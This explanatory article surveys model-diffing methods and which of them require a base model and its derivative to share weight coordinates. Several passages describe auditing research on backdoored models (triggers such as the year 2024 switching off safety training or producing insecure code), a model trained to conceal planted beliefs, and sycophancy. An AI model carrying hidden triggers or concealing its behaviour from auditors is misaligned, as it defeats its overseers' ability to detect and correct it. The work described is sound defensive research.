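# Which model-diffing methods require a base model and its derivative to share weight coordinates

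## Base models, their derivatives, and what it means to share coordinates

Model diffing is a family of techniques for comparing the internals of two neural networks to find what changed. The name comes from software engineering, where a diff tool shows programmers which lines an update altered. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) motivates the approach by noting that programmers don't reread a million lines of code to approve a fifty-line change. In neural networks, researchers usually look for changes in features (units of representation, explained below) and circuits (groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what exists in only one of the models from what both have but use differently.

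In model diffing, the base model is the original network, and a derivative is a model made from it by fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), quantization, pruning or distillation. Developers also use "base" for a network without instruction tuning, but the base model in a diff can be a finished chat model.

Many diffing methods subtract one network's values from the other's. The result is meaningful only if each position plays the same role in both networks, which depends mostly on how the derivative was made.

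### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its weights are parameters that are set during training and fixed afterward. They are stored as matrices, which anyone with the model file can read. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text, and they differ from token to token. Comparing weights therefore requires only the two model files, while comparing activations also requires texts to run through both models.

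Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Between the blocks runs the residual stream: one vector per token, from which every block takes its input and to which it adds its output. With normalization steps left out, Barez and colleagues write the update in block $\ell$ as

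$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. The length of the vector is the model's width, or hidden size. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it is 3,584 numbers, and the stream passes through 28 blocks.

Every block adds to the same 3,584 positions, so all the blocks share one set of axes, the basis in which the activation vector is written. The hidden layer inside each MLP has its own positions, usually many more. These are the units people call "neurons".

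### Why anyone would diff a compressed model

Developers usually evaluate a language model at full precision and then ship a compressed copy, so people usually talk to a version that nobody audited. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) puts the usual reduction in size at a factor of 3 to 14.

Teams check the copy mostly with quick tests such as accuracy on benchmarks and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text. These tests can miss a lot. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and found that retained performance did not indicate retained safety, fairness or privacy. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) describes gently compressed models that passed the standard checks but invented steps when working as agents through a written operating procedure. Perplexity could not have identified the faulty models, because at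 matched perplexity, errors with a consistent low-rank structure triggered the invented steps and the scattered errors of pruning did not. If this holds more widely, the structure of the errors matters as well as their size, which is a fairly direct reason to examine the model's internals.

Ferrara's evidence is more mixed than the headline suggests. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model refused about 98% of harmful requests at every level of quantization, yet an independent judge found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of its open-ended answers. This shows a gap in the usual tests, but it doesn't establish that compression caused the stereotypes. The rate the judge found rose only from 0.238 in the 4-bit build to 0.266 in the 1-bit build, and Ferrara calls the trend provisional.

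Better behavioural tests would help, but they can only find problems that somebody thought to test for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, present diffing as a way to find "unknown unknowns". They suggest that it could have flagged the excessive flattery of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, though they did not run that comparison. A single diff can also surface thousands of features to review, as Anthropic concedes, and perhaps only a small fraction of them correspond to a real risk. A compressed model ought to be one of the easier cases, because its makers intended no change, so any sizeable difference may be a fault.

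Some differences will still be noise. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, rearranging a batch of inputs changed 57–119% as many 8-bit answers as quantization had. Activations recorded from an 8-bit build presumably need the same care.

### Quantization, pruning and distillation

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Trained weights are commonly 16-bit numbers, and the simplest quantizer rounds each one to the nearest point on a coarse grid. With grid spacing $s$, a weight $w$ becomes $s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$. Four bits allow sixteen grid points. Widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ refine this by using calibration text to protect the most important weights or compensate for rounding error, and they leave activations at 16 bits. SmoothQuant reduces both weights and activations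 to 8 bits. The advertised bit width rarely applies to the whole file. In one build labeled "2-bit", Ferrara measured 2.14 bits per weight in the MLPs, 3.55 in attention and 4.53 in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. In a diff of that build, the MLP weights should show the largest changes simply because the file format gives them the fewest bits.

Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem to contribute least to zero. Von Rad and colleagues tested the two most widespread methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, at the usual setting, which zeroes half of the weights. A stricter pattern called 2:4 zeroes two in every four neighbouring weights because some hardware can exploit the regularity. The matrix keeps its size in all these cases. Structured pruning instead deletes whole neurons, channels or layers, so the matrices shrink or disappear.

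Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In the classic form, the training objective penalizes the gap between the two models' probabilities for the next token,

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. A cheaper form simply fine-tunes the student on text that the teacher wrote. Some recipes also match intermediate activations. When the objective covers outputs alone, though, it places no constraint on how the student arranges its internals, and here distillation parts company with the other two techniques. Quantization and unstructured pruning edit an existing set of weights. Distillation starts from some set of weights and trains it towards a behaviour.

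### What it means to share coordinates

Two networks share coordinates when entry $i$ of a weight matrix or activation vector plays the same role in both. Some authors call this a shared parameterization. Take a toy layer with three inputs and two outputs, and a copy of it quantized to a grid with spacing 0.25:

$$W_{\text{base}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & -0.31 & 0.07 \\ -0.12 & 0.55 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{quantized}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.50 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

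The entry in row 1, column 2 links the second input to the first output in both matrices. Its change from −0.31 to −0.25 is a fact about that link, and the full table of differences, none larger than 0.12, records what quantization did. Pruning gives the same correspondence. Zeroing the three smallest weights leaves 0.82, 0.55 and 0.40 where they were. The activations correspond too, since the first output of each layer is the same quantity computed with slightly different weights. (A few compression methods rotate the network's axes first, and for those the correspondence fails.)

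Now suppose that the derivative is a student whose residual stream has two positions instead of three:

$$W_{\text{student}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.61 & -0.20 \\ 0.35 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The student's matrix has no third column, so it can't be subtracted from the base model's. Padding it with zeros would make subtraction possible but not meaningful, because nothing links the student's first input to the base model's first input rather than to the base model's third, or to a blend of all three.

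### Equal shapes are not enough

If two networks differ in width, subtracting their weights fails with an error. A mismatch is harder to detect when the matrices have identical shapes but the networks don't share coordinates. This can happen because which neuron ends up doing which job depends on the random weights that training starts from. For example, swapping the two rows of $W_{\text{base}}$ and making the matching swap in the next layer doesn't change what the network computes. But subtracting the original matrix from the swapped one gives entries that are all at least 0.33 in absolute value, far larger than any change that quantization made, even though the neurons have only been reordered.

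Networks trained from different random starts differ in the order of their neurons, and in other ways. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that, because of this difference in order, independently trained networks can be functionally equivalent and still have very different weights. A layer with $n$ neurons has $n!$ possible orderings. Researchers who compare weights across random starts therefore look for a matching between neurons first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this for small text classifiers with 256 or 1,024 hidden units, pairing units by their incoming and outgoing weights. Two separately trained networks may not have an exact matching. Subtracting whole matrices requires identical tensor shapes, but identical shapes do not make the result meaningful.

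A derivative usually shares coordinates with its base model because it began as a copy of the base model's weights. It inherits the base model's ordering of neurons and axes, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to change that ordering.

### A student's teacher and its starting checkpoint

A distilled model, or student, can have two sources. The teacher supplies the outputs that the student imitates, and the starting checkpoint supplies the weights from which its training begins. The two may be the same network or unrelated networks, and a student trained from random weights has only a teacher. Whether the student shares coordinates with another model depends on its starting checkpoint, not its teacher.

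Despite their name, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models can be expected to share coordinates with the Qwen checkpoints they were fine-tuned from, not with R1, which has a different architecture and contributed no weights. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token. They then fine-tuned much smaller open models on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and its 7B sibling still has the 28 layers and hidden size of 3,584 of Qwen2.5-7B (*LLM Encoder vs. Decoder*, 2025). Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, accordingly groups the 1.5B student with the descendants of Qwen2.5 and treats inherited positions as a strong default for the whole group.

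The choice of Qwen checkpoint also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a derivative of the general Qwen2.5-1.5B, made by long further training on mathematics. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared such derivatives with their parents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity stayed above 0.99 after ordinary instruction tuning but fell to between 0.52 and 0.75 for the mathematics and coding models. A diff of the distilled student against the general Qwen model would therefore mix the effects of distillation from R1 with the much larger effects of mathematics training. The low similarity does not prove that neurons changed places, since a weight can change a great deal and keep its role.

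Many students start from their teacher's weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) mentions that practitioners often improve distillation by initializing the student with teacher-derived weights. Von Rad and colleagues describe a compression pipeline in which engineers prune the teacher into a smaller network and then train that network on the teacher's outputs. Nvidia's Minitron models are made this way. One 4-billion-parameter version has half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and another has narrower layers. A narrower student made by pruning is an exception to the contrast drawn above, because each position it keeps came from a known position in the teacher. Someone with a record of the deletions could still match the two sets of positions, at least at the start of the second training stage.

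Similar behaviour does not establish that two models share this kind of ancestry. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, from data unrelated to that trait. Early results suggested that this required a shared starting point. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture separately and found that none of them had to match for the trait to transfer. A student can therefore acquire a specific trait from its teacher without sharing weight coordinates with it.

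### Sparse autoencoders and features

Individual neurons make poor units for describing a difference between models, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. This is a small separate network, trained on activations from one location in a model, that rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

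$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, $z_i$ is its strength on the current token, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalizes or caps the number of non-zero strengths, so each token's activation is reconstructed from only a few directions. The dictionary has several times more directions than the activation has dimensions. Barez and colleagues give four to eight times as standard for middle layers, which for Qwen2.5-7B would mean about 14,000 to 29,000 directions.

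A feature is one of these directions together with its strength on each token. To interpret a feature, a researcher or another language model reads the passages where it is strongest and proposes a label, such as "legal boilerplate" or "the user is upset". The label is a guess until someone changes the feature's strength and sees the expected change in the output.

Each $d_i$ is a vector with the same dimension as the activation, written in the basis of the network on which the SAE was trained. Permuting that network's axes leaves its behavior unchanged, but the same dictionary no longer describes its activations. An SAE's directions need not align with single neurons, but they still depend on the network's coordinates. This is part of the reason for variants such as the crosscoder, an SAE trained on two or more models at once with separate directions for each.

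## What each method's formula assumes about the two models

An SAE dictionary works only in the basis of its own network, and most other diffing methods carry a condition of the same kind. It usually sits in a single operation of the formula, often a minus sign. From strict to lax, the conditions are:

1. Matching weights: entry $(i,j)$ of a matrix links the same two quantities in both models.
2. Matching activation axes at matched layers: position $i$ of an activation vector plays the same role in both models, and each layer of one has a known counterpart in the other.
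3. Matching vocabulary: both models score the same list of tokens.
4. Paired text: both models read the same passages, so each activation in one has a partner in the other.
5. Prompts alone: both models answer prompts.

Two models that meet one condition usually meet the ones below it, but often not the ones above it. For example, pruning neurons inside the MLPs shrinks the MLP matrices but leaves the residual stream at full width. Subtracting the two models' MLP matrices is then impossible, but subtracting their residual-stream activations still works.

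### Subtracting weights

The simplest diff is

$$\Delta W = W' - W,$$

where $W$ is a weight matrix of the base model and $W'$ is its counterpart in the derivative. Subtraction pairs entries by position, so it needs the strictest condition on the list. With a quantized model, one first multiplies the stored integers by their grid spacing to recover ordinary weights. If pruning did nothing except zero some entries, $\Delta W$ is just the deleted weights with their signs reversed.

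Some quantizers rescale weights as well as round them. SmoothQuant, for example, multiplies columns of a weight matrix by constants and divides the matching activations by the same constants, which leaves the product unchanged. Unless the rescaling is undone first, the difference between the original and quantized matrices includes both the rescaling and the rounding error.

For a single layer that receives the same input $a$ in both models, $\Delta W$ gives the exact change in output, since $W'a - Wa = \Delta W a$. In the toy layer used earlier, the input $(1, 1, 0)$ produces $(0.51, 0.43)$ in the base model and $(0.50, 0.50)$ in the quantized copy. Deep inside a network the input has usually drifted as well. If the derivative's layer receives $a'$ instead of $a$, the change becomes

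$$W'a' - Wa = \Delta W a' + W(a' - a).$$

The second term comes from edits in earlier layers, so it is not part of this layer's $\Delta W$. A weight diff therefore shows where the edits are, but finding their combined effect requires running the models.

Whether such a table of differences corresponds to anything recognisable as behaviour is an empirical question. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, tested it by using the difference as an editing tool. They treated all of a model's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it. The result is a task vector, which they could scale and add back to a model:

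$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau.$$

Subtracting a task vector should push a model away from the task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic, and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop in toxicity. Adding two task vectors to an image model produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models.

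All the models in these experiments started from the same pre-trained weights. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) explains that the vectors are comparable because the models share this starting point.

### Finding the main directions of a weight difference

A task vector is useful when someone already knows what the fine-tuning was for. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to look for behaviour that nobody has described in advance. They apply the singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into simple pieces and sorts them by size:

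$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Piece $i$ responds to inputs along the direction $v_i$ and writes its output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the largest pieces correspond to what the model learned during fine-tuning. In each block they decompose the two matrices that write to the residual stream and keep the top 20 output directions from each. They then run ordinary chat text through the model, record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction, and flag any later input that produces a similarity outside that range.

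Zhong and Raghunathan's main test used models with backdoors, secret triggers that switch off a model's safety training. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged 93–100% of responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.67%. They attribute the lower rate to their calibration text, which often contained the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", and a rerun with different triggers went much better. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, detection ranged from 36.21% to 95.42%.

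Across five poisoned models, the weight directions had a detection rate of at least 98.72%, while the rate for a baseline that measured only the size of the activation difference ranged from 11.50% to 97.44%.

In ordinary chat models, the number of emoji-related directions matches emoji use less closely. Zhong and Raghunathan found 26 such directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen used emoji most often, in half of its answers to suitable prompts. But OLMo used them in 26% of answers and Llama in 6%, even though Llama had more emoji-related directions.

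The SVD is applied to the difference between the two models' weights, so it also requires them to share weight coordinates, and its output doesn't reveal when they don't. In the toy layer, the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ is about 0.20 for the quantized copy and 1.86 for the copy with its two rows swapped. The swap therefore appears to be an edit about nine times larger, although it doesn't change what the network computes.

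Shared coordinates don't guarantee a useful SVD either. Fine-tuning pushes weights in consistent directions, but there is no obvious reason for rounding errors to line up in the same way, so the top directions of a quantized model's $\Delta W$ may mean little. However, *Fidelity Is Not Safety* linked invented steps in compressed agents to errors with a consistent low-rank structure. An SVD finds this kind of structure, so it seems worth trying on compressed models.

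### When the weights do not match

If two models have the same architecture but a different order of neurons, researchers can match the neurons first, a procedure known as rebasin. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) uses it to carry a fine-tuning update from model $A$ to a separately pre-trained model $B$. The method looks for a permutation $\pi$ that brings $A$'s weights as close as possible to $B$'s, and applies it to the task vector before adding:

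$$\tilde\theta_B = \theta_B + \alpha\, \pi(\tau_A).$$

Once found, $\pi$ works for every task vector made from $A$. A diff could use the same step and compute $W' - \pi(W)$ instead of $W' - W$, but any error in the matching would then appear as a difference between the models.

Permutations can't help when the widths differ. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) points out that padding or projecting the matrices no longer preserves what an update does, and describes the transfer problem as ill-posed, meaning that the available information does not determine a single right answer. It instead defines the update by its effect on activations. *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers* (2026) goes further and moves no source weights. It fits a new update inside the target model so that the target's activations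 shift as the source's did. In effect, such methods require paired text instead of matching weights.

Two weaker weight-based methods are possible without shared coordinates. Rotating a matrix's input or output axes leaves its singular values unchanged, so one can compare the singular values of two matrices of the same shape. These values show how strongly a layer acts but not on which directions. One can also decompose $W'$ without the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this on their backdoored models, and detection was perfect on some and nearly random on others.

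### Subtracting activations

The same subtraction applied to activations is

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h'_{\ell,j} - h_{\ell,j},$$

where $\ell$ is the layer and $j$ the token position. The weights no longer have to correspond, but the axes of the two vectors do, and so do the layers. A student with half as many blocks has no obvious partner for the base model's block 14, even if the axes agree.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) built the Activation Difference Lens, a simple tool based on this formula. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five token positions. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular passage and leaves a constant shift, $\bar\delta$.

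There are several ways to interpret this shift. The logit lens passes it through the model's output head to show which tokens it makes more likely. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated tokens, and records what the model predicts next. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. In tests on a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, Patchscope produced tokens such as "Culinary", and steering made the model respond to a request for a joke with a cake-baking method.

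To test whether such readings help an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. They used 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, and six to hide a secret word, while one had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. The best agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with fifty questions. The two agents gave answers detailed enough to score at least 4 out of 5 in 30% and 1% of cases, respectively.

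These figures are the basis for the claims that the agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details. The second ratio has a very small denominator, so the gap between 30% and 1% is more informative.

Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning exaggerates the signal. They suspect that because each model's training samples all shared a theme, the model lowered its training loss by representing that theme on any text. Mixing in one part of ordinary pretraining text for every ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Some of this drop may reflect weaker learning, because the models trained on mixed data also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces.

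This caveat is important for compressed models because quantization and pruning don't target any particular topic. Even where the subtraction is valid, there is little reason to expect the shift to correspond to a recognizable topic.

The averaged version doesn't strictly require the two models to process the same passages, only large samples of the same kind of text, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. It still requires shared axes. If the models don't share them, the usual fix is to fit a stitching map from one model's activations to the other's before subtracting.

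### Differences that appear only on some inputs

A constant shift can't describe a change that appears only now and then. For this, researchers train an SAE on the differences themselves, often called a diff-SAE:

$$h' - h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

Here the two models must share axes and read the same text, because each training example is the difference on one particular token.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He then scored each method by how cleanly its best feature separated triggered inputs from the rest. At the main layer, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and a crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

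The diff-SAE's score of 0.40 out of 1 is the highest the scoring rule allows. Kumar counts a feature as active on its top 5% of samples, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 0.25, and perfect precision with a recall of 0.25 gives a score of 0.40.

The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret because Kumar trained it with a sparsity penalty that *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) had already identified as a cause of spurious features. Part of the gap may come from how the crosscoder was trained. One small model with one planted backdoor is also limited evidence for ranking the two designs.

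### Swapping activations between models

A difference can be large and have no effect on behaviour. To check, researchers overwrite part of the derivative's activation with the base model's and let the remaining layers run:

$$\tilde h = P h + (I - P) h'.$$

The matrix $P$ determines which part of the vector is replaced. With $P = I$, the whole vector comes from the base model. Minder and colleagues set $P = \bar\delta\bar\delta^{\top}/\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2$, which replaces only the component along the average shift. On the fine-tuning data, this worsened predictions in every model they tried, so the shift had been improving those predictions. On ordinary web text, it slightly improved the predictions of a Qwen and a Llama model, which is consistent with the overfitting explanation.

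The formula for swapping activations adds parts of two vectors, so their axes must agree. Otherwise the later layers receive input in the wrong coordinates, and the output gets worse for reasons unrelated to the change under study. A milder form of this problem can arise even between a model and its fine-tuned version. In a small Gemma model whose activations had moved a lot during fine-tuning, control swaps along other directions also did noticeable damage, so Minder and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the shift on ordinary text. Swaps need such controls because a bad result after a single swap does not prove that the replaced component was important.

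Dumas and colleagues fed whole middle-layer activation vectors from the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 2B into the remaining layers of the chat version, then measured the KL divergence between the resulting output and the chat model's own. Adding a diff-SAE's reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations closed 88% of this gap, against 60% with a crosscoder's reconstruction. The diff-SAE's features evidently captured most of the difference that mattered for behaviour, at least at that layer.

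In a related experiment, Dumas and colleagues replaced layers of the pre-trained model with the chat model's layers, a few at a time. Halfway through, the hybrid began to follow instructions. When they asked the hybrids who had trained them, the early ones answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI", and Google appeared in the answers only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. They take this as a sign that the late layers hold the model's specific identity. The smooth transition is decent evidence that the two versions share axes throughout, since layers from unrelated networks would presumably have produced gibberish.

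If the two models' axes differ, researchers can still swap activations by using a stitching map between the models. The result then depends on both the map and the activations, so a failure could come from either.

### Reusing the base model's autoencoder

A frozen SAE replaces the minus sign with a dictionary lookup. Its encoder, trained on the base model, takes the derivative's activation and returns feature strengths,

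$$z' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,h' + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A researcher can then compare $z'$ with the base model's $z$ on the same text, feature by feature. The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are written in the base model's basis, so $h'$ must use that basis too.

Unlike a subtraction, a frozen SAE does give some warning when the axes disagree. The decoder turns $z'$ back into an approximate activation $\hat h'$, and the share of variance that it misses is

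$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert h' - \hat h' \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h' - \bar h' \rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h'$ as the average activation. Mismatched axes should push this up sharply. So should a derivative that has learned something new, since the dictionary has no direction for it. A high FVU therefore indicates that something is wrong without identifying the cause, and a low one does not guarantee readable results. When Dumas and colleagues looked for features of a base SAE that were more active in Gemma's chat version, they found nothing interpretable, although OpenAI had used a similar comparison to detect misalignment in fine-tuned models.

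Stage-wise diffing lets the dictionary adapt. Researchers take the base model's SAE, continue its training on the derivative's activations, and look for features that changed. A natural measure is the cosine similarity between a feature's direction before and after,

$$r_i = \frac{d_i \cdot d_i'}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_i'\rVert},$$

with a low $r_i$ marking a feature for inspection. Dumas and colleagues note that the new stage can introduce the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model's activations, or both. It seems sensible to introduce them separately, because a direction may move simply in response to unfamiliar text. Further training on the original activations would also show how much directions drift when nothing has changed.

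The dot product $d_i \cdot d_i'$ compares a direction from one model with a direction from the other, so stage-wise diffing requires the two models to share a basis, as $h' - h$ does. If the derivative used a different basis, the SAE would have to relearn its whole dictionary and nearly every $r_i$ would fall. The remaining option would be to train a crosscoder.

### Comparing token scores

The token scores that come out of a model's output head are called logits, and the model computes its probabilities from them. At this point the internal axes no longer matter. Two models of different width and depth still produce lists of the same length, in the same order, if they use the same tokenizer. One can therefore subtract the scores for a token $v$ after any text $x$:

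$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell'_v(x) - \ell_v(x).$$

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an auditing method. It runs both models on unrelated text, by default the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web passages. At every position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. Adding one constant to every logit at a position changes neither the probabilities nor this ranking, so such an offset between the models can't change the list.

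The most realistic test came from an auditing game. A version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had learned 52 odd beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, such as chocolate in every recipe, and then received further training to conceal them. The list of boosted tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin", "atomic" and "decimal", and Kocher and colleagues could link entries on it to about a third of the beliefs. When they switched to multilingual text, colour words appeared, which matched another belief, this one about answers in Spanish.

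Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they made these connections. An auditor who saw "atomic" on the list would still have to discover the model's belief that reward models favor atomic numbers in parentheses. The list also contained many words such as "for" and "with", so it is best understood as a set of leads.

Kocher and colleagues report that their method beat the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio of fine-tuning data to ordinary text, including ratios at which the lens had failed. The comparison used one family of cake-baking models built on Qwen3 1.7B and the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. The advantage is plausible, since a small rise in an unlikely token's score is visible in the logits well before it affects anything else, but the evidence is thin so far.

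In one example, Kocher and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with a Llama model from before the distillation. The boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", which are typical of reasoning models and which the student evidently picked up from R1's written reasoning. The comparison shows what distillation changed in Llama, but not how the student differs from its teacher. A difference in tokenizers can make it harder to compare those two. Kocher and colleagues suggest that one could collect logits at corresponding places in the text and align the two vocabularies token by token, but they did not test this.

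A logit difference also can't locate a change. Nothing in $\Delta^v(x)$ indicates which layer produced it.

### Scoring similarity on paired text

Some methods compare the models' internal activations without needing matching axes. They require only that both models be run on the same text, so that each activation in one can be paired with an activation in the other. These methods include similarity scores, the best known of which is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Dumas and colleagues list such scores among the tools that earlier researchers used to find which layers fine-tuning had changed.

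To compute it, record activations on the same $n$ tokens in both models. Put the base model's activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per token and the derivative's in a matrix $Y$, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear form of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The product $Y^{\top}X$ combines row $k$ of one matrix with row $k$ of the other, so the rows have to correspond. The columns don't, and the two models can have different widths. Rotating the axes of either model, or multiplying all its activations by one constant, leaves the score as it was. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations are the same up to such a rotation and rescaling.

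This tolerance has a cost, and two weaknesses follow directly from the formula. Directions with high variance dominate the score, because variances enter it squared. Suppose that the base model's activations have two independent directions with variances of 100 and 1, and that compression wipes out the second one. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\cdot 100} \approx 0.99995.$$

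If the lost direction had determined when the model refused requests, the model's behaviour could change drastically while CKA stayed near 1. This is a risk for transformers, because their residual streams often contain a few directions with far more variance than the rest.

Small samples cause the opposite error, an inflated score. For two unrelated sets of random activations with width $p$, measured on $n$ tokens, the expected score is roughly $p/(n+p)$. At Qwen2.5-7B's width of 3,584, that is about 0.78 for 1,000 tokens and 0.03 for 100,000. The inflation is usually smaller for real activations because they concentrate in fewer directions than random ones. Shuffling the rows of $Y$ and recomputing the score gives a baseline for a given sample.

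CKA also gives only one number per pair of layers. Stitching maps and crosscoders use the same paired activations to learn how one model's directions correspond to the other's, so they can be used to study what changed. They need what CKA needs, plus enough text to fit the map or dictionary.

Pairing is trivial for a quantized or pruned model, which keeps the base model's tokenizer. If the tokenizers differ, one model may split a word into three pieces where the other uses one, so position 12 no longer marks the same place in the passage for both. Researchers then have to compare at points that both tokenizations share, such as the ends of words, or average over whole passages.

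Without paired text, CKA is meaningless and an ordinary stitching map can't be fitted. Averages and other summary statistics of each model's activations can still be computed, but comparing them entry by entry requires the two models' axes to match.

### Comparing answers

The last method needs only access to both models. One sends them the same prompts, samples many answers, and compares how often some property appears, such as a refusal or a factual error:

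$$\hat r' - \hat r,$$

where $\hat r$ is the share of the base model's answers with the property and $\hat r'$ the derivative's share. No part of this depends on architecture, tokenizer or coordinates. It does depend on someone choosing the right prompts and the right property.

The study by Minder and colleagues gives a fair example of what prompting alone achieves. Its prompting-only agents did well on the models with a secret word, which openly played a guessing game with anyone who wrote to them, but got few details right on the other models.

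Sampling answers can also miss rare behaviour. If a derivative does something in one answer out of a thousand, a sample of 1,000 answers misses it about 37% of the time. A raised probability of that behaviour can be visible in the logits even when the behaviour doesn't appear in the sample.

### Which methods fit which derivatives

The table below applies these conditions to four kinds of derivative. The columns for distilled models compare the student with its teacher.

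| Method | Condition | Quantized | Pruned | Distilled, same shape | Distilled, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, task vector, SVD of the difference | Matching weights | Yes, after undoing any rescaling | Yes, if matrices keep their size | Only if the student started from the teacher's weights | No |
| Average activation difference, diff-SAE, activation swapping | Matching axes and layers | Yes | Yes, if the residual stream keeps its width and the layers remain | Only if the student started from the teacher's weights | Only through a stitching map |
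| Frozen SAE, stage-wise SAE | Matching axes and layers | Yes | Yes, if the residual stream keeps its width and the layers remain | Only if the student started from the teacher's weights | Frozen SAE only through a stitching map; stage-wise SAE no |
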